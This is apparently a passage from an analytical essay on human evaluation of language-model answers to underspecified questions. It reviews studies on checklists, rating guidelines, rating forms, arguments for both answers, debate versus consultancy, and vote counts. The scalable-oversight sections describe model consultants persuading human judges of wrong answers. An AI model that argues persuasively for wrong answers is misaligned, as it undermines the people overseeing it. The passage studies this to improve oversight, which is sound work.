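Giving context only to the evaluator can also reveal what models assume about users who don't describe themselves. Malaviya and colleagues used this method to study GPT-4o's default answers. For each characteristic, such as age or income, they tested up to 1,000 queries where it mattered but the query gave no hint of it. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the answers as best suited to Western, better-off, and young and middle-aged users.

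The answers also suited people with a basic understanding of the subject better than they suited experts. Malaviya and colleagues call the cultural and economic pattern a potential bias that needs stronger support from human ratings, which covered only 25 queries for each of three characteristics.

The reported correlations between Gemini's ratings and people's don't confirm the bias either, because they show only whether the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. People could agree with Gemini about which answers are more relevant to whom and still see a much smaller gap in relevance between, say, Western and Eastern readers. To confirm the bias, researchers would need to compare the average human ratings for each group.

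Telling the model who is asking may not remove the differences between groups. In a further test, GPT-4o received the asker's characteristic before writing its answer, and Gemini, rather than people, rated how well the answer suited the asker. The ratings still varied considerably between groups, particularly for gender and age, and for the length and level of detail the asker wanted.

A default that suits some people better than others can be reasonable. If most people who ask a question in English live in Western countries, it may make sense for a model to answer as if the asker does too when it has no other information about them. But those answers will suit other people less well, and evaluators may have trouble noticing this. Most of the evaluators in these trials came from the United States and the United Kingdom. An American who reads an answer about saving for retirement that recommends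 a 401(k), a pension account offered by American employers, may not notice that the answer is based on an assumption about the asker.

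## Trials of checklists, opposing arguments and assisted research

Evaluators who know that the person asking about coffee has hypertension may still read the answers carelessly or fail to check the facts. Researchers have tried to address this with checklists, arguments for each answer and time for online research. Checklists and rating instructions are mainly meant to make judgments more consistent, while arguments and research are meant to help people catch wrong answers they would otherwise accept. None of these procedures gives evaluators information about the person asking, so they can only indirectly prevent answers that don't suit that person.

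### Yes-or-no tests

Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *LMUNIT*, had 15 experienced annotators choose between answers to 20 queries. One group only picked the better answer. Before choosing, a second group judged each answer against a general five-point description of quality, and a third group answered four to eight yes-or-no questions about each answer. Four experienced annotators had written these questions for each query to check that the answers were accurate and based on the retrieved documents.

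The published figures imply five people per group, so we can work out how the votes split. The last row shows the average result expected from random votes.

| How annotators chose | Agreement rate | Kappa | Split 5–0 | Split 4–1 | Split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 71% | 0.04 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| General description of quality | 80% | 0.32 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Specific yes-or-no tests | 86% | 0.52 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
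| At random | 69% | 0 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |

When annotators chose freely, their judgments were barely more consistent than chance. The specific tests made a large difference, but the groups contained different people, so one or two careless annotators could account for part of the gap.

The experiment measured whether the annotators agreed, not whether they chose well. Those who used the specific tests picked the answer that passed the most tests 89% of the time, so the people who wrote the tests had largely decided the result. Suppose the test writers picture a healthy person asking about coffee. They might ask whether an answer mentions antioxidants, alertness and a safe daily amount, and the annotators could then all choose the answer about benefits. If the writers had pictured a patient with hypertension, the annotators could have agreed just as strongly on the answer about blood pressure.

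In another part of the study, one query was about how health records, data analysis and common technical standards improve patient care. One test of the answer was whether it covered the challenges addressed in a particular US federal plan for 2015–2020, which the query didn't mention. Covering them might be essential for someone studying the plan but irrelevant to a hospital manager.

When people choose freely between answers, their disagreement can suggest that they read the question differently. A checklist hides that evidence if its writers have already settled on one reading. The writers could preserve it by creating tests for each kind of asker and reporting the results separately.

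Checklists raised agreement here without any information about the asker, so they may explain part of the gain in the trial by Malaviya and colleagues, which provided context and a checklist together.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a model to score answers and compared its scores with recorded human choices. Eight general questions, such as whether an answer was correct, clear and complete, predicted those choices better than tests written for each query. Weighting the general questions unequally to fit people's choices raised agreement with those choices on one benchmark from 90.5% to 93.5%, although the researchers used some of that benchmark's data to choose the weights. Any single set of weights suits an average asker, but a student might care more about completeness and someone in a hurry more about brevity.

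### Preferences written into the instructions

Rating instructions can make evaluators more consistent by specifying what to do when they have no clear preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected for training reward models. Annotators could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or reject both, but they couldn't declare a tie. If two answers seemed equally good, the guidelines called for rating the shorter one slightly better.

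This rule can put a model ahead even if people don't prefer its answers overall. If 20% of pairs are really ties and the other votes split evenly, a model that always writes the shorter answer will win 60% of the comparisons (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5). Someone who saw only the votes might conclude that people prefer short answers. The rule may help offset a preference for long answers, but anyone using the data needs to know about it.

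Under the guidelines, annotators should also generally prefer answers whose paragraphs, lists or tables make them more readable. A preference for lists in this dataset may therefore partly reflect the instructions.

Under the guidelines, the better answer to an ambiguous question is generally the one that addresses the ambiguity, and sometimes the best reply is a clarifying question. But annotators may not mark an answer down for ignoring an ambiguity if it follows a natural interpretation that is clear to readers. So an annotator who thinks it natural to assume that a coffee drinker is healthy could accept an answer that covers only the benefits. Annotators also had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, where the asker's circumstances often matter most.

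The researchers collected three to five votes on each pair and kept the three that agreed best. They dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points on the scale from −3 to 3. They then reported a kappa of 0.89, using a version that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

Suppose five annotators give the coffee answers scores of −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favor the answer about benefits. The procedure averages the first three scores and records −2. It discards the other two, although those annotators may have been thinking of someone with hypertension. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering contributed to the high agreement. Their agreement figure therefore can't be compared with the 0.52 that Saad-Falcon and colleagues found, and it doesn't show that people agree about underspecified questions.

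### Different rating forms

The rating form people use may also affect the result. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared four rating forms and two ways of collecting comments. Each of 20 people used one form to judge the same eight texts, two by each of four models. The texts explained why a research institute conducts listening tests.

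| Form | What evaluators did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Scored each text on a five-point scale | 26 minutes |
| Agreement | Answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" for each criterion | 33 minutes |
| Best–worst | Picked the best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes |
| Pairwise | Compared every text with every other text | 61 minutes |

GPT-4 came first and Mistral 7B last on all four forms. Luminous Base came second and Llama 2 third on the pairwise form, but their order was reversed on the other three. Popp and colleagues report lower correlations between the forms than these rankings would produce, so it is unclear how much the results differed between forms. Only five people used each form, so the reversal could also reflect differences between the people.

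The choice of texts also affected which model won. The researchers had picked one of the best and one of the worst texts from each model and averaged their results. GPT-4 won because its two texts were similar in quality. On every form, another model's best text beat both of them, so GPT-4 would have lost if only the best texts had been compared.

Three of the five people who made pairwise comparisons found the task tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim. Shorter sessions might therefore make evaluators rely less on surface cues. Unlike a forced choice, a rating scale lets an evaluator record that both answers are good.

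Nine of the 20 participants also found it hard to judge whether a text was "honest", partly because they couldn't know what its author intended. Many weren't sure whether to judge how faithfully a text reproduced the source or how well it answered the question. An evaluator can therefore face underspecified criteria as well as an underspecified question.

### Arguments for both answers

A more ambitious approach is to show evaluators the case for each answer before they choose. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The approach comes from research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

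In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people from Prolific four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had picked the right one for three of each person's four questions. Participants knew that the model was usually right, but not which of its answers were wrong.

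Participants first gave their own answer and said how likely it was to be right. Half then read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Everyone chatted with the model and gave a final probability. They spent about seven minutes on a typical question and had no other sources.

The researchers measured changes of opinion in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that someone assigns to an answer. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has about 1.1 and 90% has about 2.2. The Bradley–Terry model measures a lead on the same scale. The scale is useful because going from 90% to 99% takes much stronger evidence than going from 50% to 59%, although both are rises of nine percentage points.

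| Measure | Chat only | Arguments, then chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the model's answer, in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Where that shift would take someone who began at 50% | 83% | 74% |
| Final accuracy | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

People who read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer. They were also right more often when the model was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Overall, the arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy. Accuracy averaged 0.71 across both groups, below the 0.75 people would have scored by accepting all of the model's answers.

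In the published figures, the model was wrong on 192 questions, one per person, and participants got 72 of those right. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have got about 473 of the other 576 right. By rejecting the model's answers, they avoided 72 errors but made about 103, so they did worse than if they had always accepted its answer.

Not all 72 successes came from good questioning. In 20 cases, the model supported the correct answer during the chat, even though it had got the question wrong beforehand. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions might not work against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

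The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate, as measured by the Brier score. This is the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, so it improves when people are confident in right answers and worsens when they are confident in wrong ones. People who didn't see the arguments trusted the model more, which usually helped because the model was right three times out of four. If it had been right only half the time, the greater caution of people who saw the arguments might have improved their scores.

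Reading good arguments for both answers to an underspecified question might help people realize that the better answer depends on the asker. But if the form requires a choice, they may still vote for the better-written argument. This experiment can't show which effect would be stronger, because each of its questions had one correct answer.

### Earlier trials of assistance and debate

Some earlier trials gave more encouraging results. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone.

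Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people did worse on questions of factual knowledge when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose someone knows the answers to 20% of the questions and defers to a model that is right on 75% of the rest. That person will score 80% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75) without detecting any errors in the model's reasoning.

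Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models learn more facts. I think it would last longer for underspecified questions when the asker is also the evaluator. A better model may have learned everything published about coffee and blood pressure, but it can't determine whether this asker has hypertension unless the asker mentions it or the model has access to that information.

Other studies use debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. According to Recchia et al., Michael et al. (2023) and Khan et al. (2024) found that judges made better decisions with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Khan et al. also found that more capable consultants persuaded judges more often and so made them less accurate.

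In those comparisons, the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would score 50%. In practice, a model usually argues for the answer it rates as correct, an arrangement called open consultancy. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always trusts it scores 75%. A debate that gave judges 70% accuracy would therefore be more accurate than the first arrangement but less accurate than the second.

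Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate against open consultancy with language models as judges. Debate had no consistent advantage overall. It helped when the model being judged was wrong but did harm when that model was right. Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern with human judges, but no measurable loss when the model was right. They wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which such a procedure had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading current model.

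Debate is a natural way to look for a wrong answer, because one side has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. If both answers to the coffee question are accurate, there is no factual error to expose, and the judge may reward the better debater. It might be more useful to have each side say whom its answer suits, then let the asker choose.

### Research after seeing the model's answer

Recchia and colleagues' second study gave people internet access and more time. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions each over several weeks. The questions covered subjects similar to those in the first study. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, gave a second probability, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

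A randomly chosen half of the participants also received six research questions written by GPT-4. For an item that asked for the best Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", GPT-4 used these questions to suggest looking up the words it had translated as "cry" and "scream".

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer and online research | 0.74 | 0.04 |
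| AI answer, AI research questions and online research | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Online research only (10 people, not randomized) | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The research questions didn't help. Among the first 67 people to finish, those who had them did slightly worse than those who didn't (0.72 against 0.74). The other 39 received different instructions and a $15 bonus for most correct answers, and for them the research questions made no significant difference. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert, so this was a weak test of what good guidance could do.

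In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell the difference. Yet after about 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a person who checks one of them may come to trust the conclusion too. This is plausible, but everybody in the randomized groups did research, so the evidence only compares people's confidence before and after it.

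Some increase in confidence could also have been reasonable. Suppose a checked claim turns out true 95% of the time when the conclusion is right and 80% when it is wrong. Someone who starts with 75% confidence and confirms three such claims should end up at about 83%, if the claims are independent. That person will sometimes grow more confident in a wrong answer without having reasoned badly. The stronger sign of a problem is that so much research didn't improve on accepting GPT-4's answers.

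The ten people who did research without seeing an AI answer were about as accurate on average, but their results varied much more. Two scored 0.90 and 0.88, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 0.50 and 0.58. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have made the best researchers less accurate and the worst more accurate. Ten people are too few to be sure, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

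Research could be even less helpful for choosing between two accurate answers. Evaluators will find sources that support whichever answer they start with, whether it is about antioxidants or blood pressure, but those sources would not reveal who was asking. Researchers could test having evaluators, before reading the answers, write down who might ask the question and what each person would need to know.

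### How many votes a small difference needs

Even a good procedure needs enough votes to separate a real preference from chance. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of votes, n, needed to detect a difference between two models:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

δ is how far a model's true win rate is from 50%, leaving out ties. With n independent votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√n. A 90% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level requires δ to be about 3.24 standard errors, which gives the formula.

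| True win rate, without ties | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 26,300 |
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 70% | 66 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many votes. When Malaviya and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini won 40 of the 73 verdicts that weren't ties, or 55%. If that were its true win rate, it would take more than 1,100 such verdicts to detect its lead reliably.

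Lee found that 17.6% of model pairs on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 votes, excluding ties, had a win rate within ten percentage points of 50%. Lee writes that such pairs need at least 500 votes, but the formula gives 263 for a 60% win rate, so 500 applies only to the closer contests. These figures are minimums because they assume independent votes. Several votes from one person, or on one question, usually provide less information than the same number from different people on different questions.

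Lee also proves that when the differences between models are spread evenly over many types of question, selecting questions carefully can't substantially reduce the number of votes needed. If the differences are concentrated in a few types, researchers need fewer votes if they first run a small trial to find those types and then focus on them.

Pooling votes on an underspecified question can hide differences between groups of evaluators. Suppose half the evaluators picture a healthy coffee drinker and choose the answer about benefits 70% of the time, while the other half picture someone with hypertension and choose the answer about blood pressure 70% of the time. The pooled result is 50–50, and collecting more votes would not reveal the split. If researchers record which asker each evaluator had in mind, about 66 votes per group should be enough to detect both preferences.

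Lee argues that curated sets of questions make differences easier to detect because results vary less from one question to the next. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, this variance was lower than on Arena by a factor of 1.5. Lee also claims that curated sets produce larger differences between models, but the published figures for these two sources point the other way:

| Pairs of models, from closest to least close | Difference from 50% on Arena | Votes needed | Difference from 50% on MT-Bench | Votes needed |
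|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 8.2 points | 395 | 4.7 points | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 19.0 points | 73 | 18.7 points | 75 |
| Median | 32.1 points | 26 | 28.5 points | 32 |

The comparison may be unfair to MT-Bench. Lee notes that Arena pairs with a clear winner tend to get more votes, so they are more likely to be among the well-sampled pairs in the table. Still, these figures don't support the claim that curated questions produce larger differences.

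Curation can also remove the underspecified questions. If researchers replaced "Is coffee good for you?" with "How much coffee can an adult with hypertension safely drink?", evaluators would probably agree more and the researchers would need fewer votes. But the results wouldn't show how well the models answer people who don't mention their health. Lee recommends open-ended questions for learning how models will perform in real use, and curated ones for ranking models on a limited budget.
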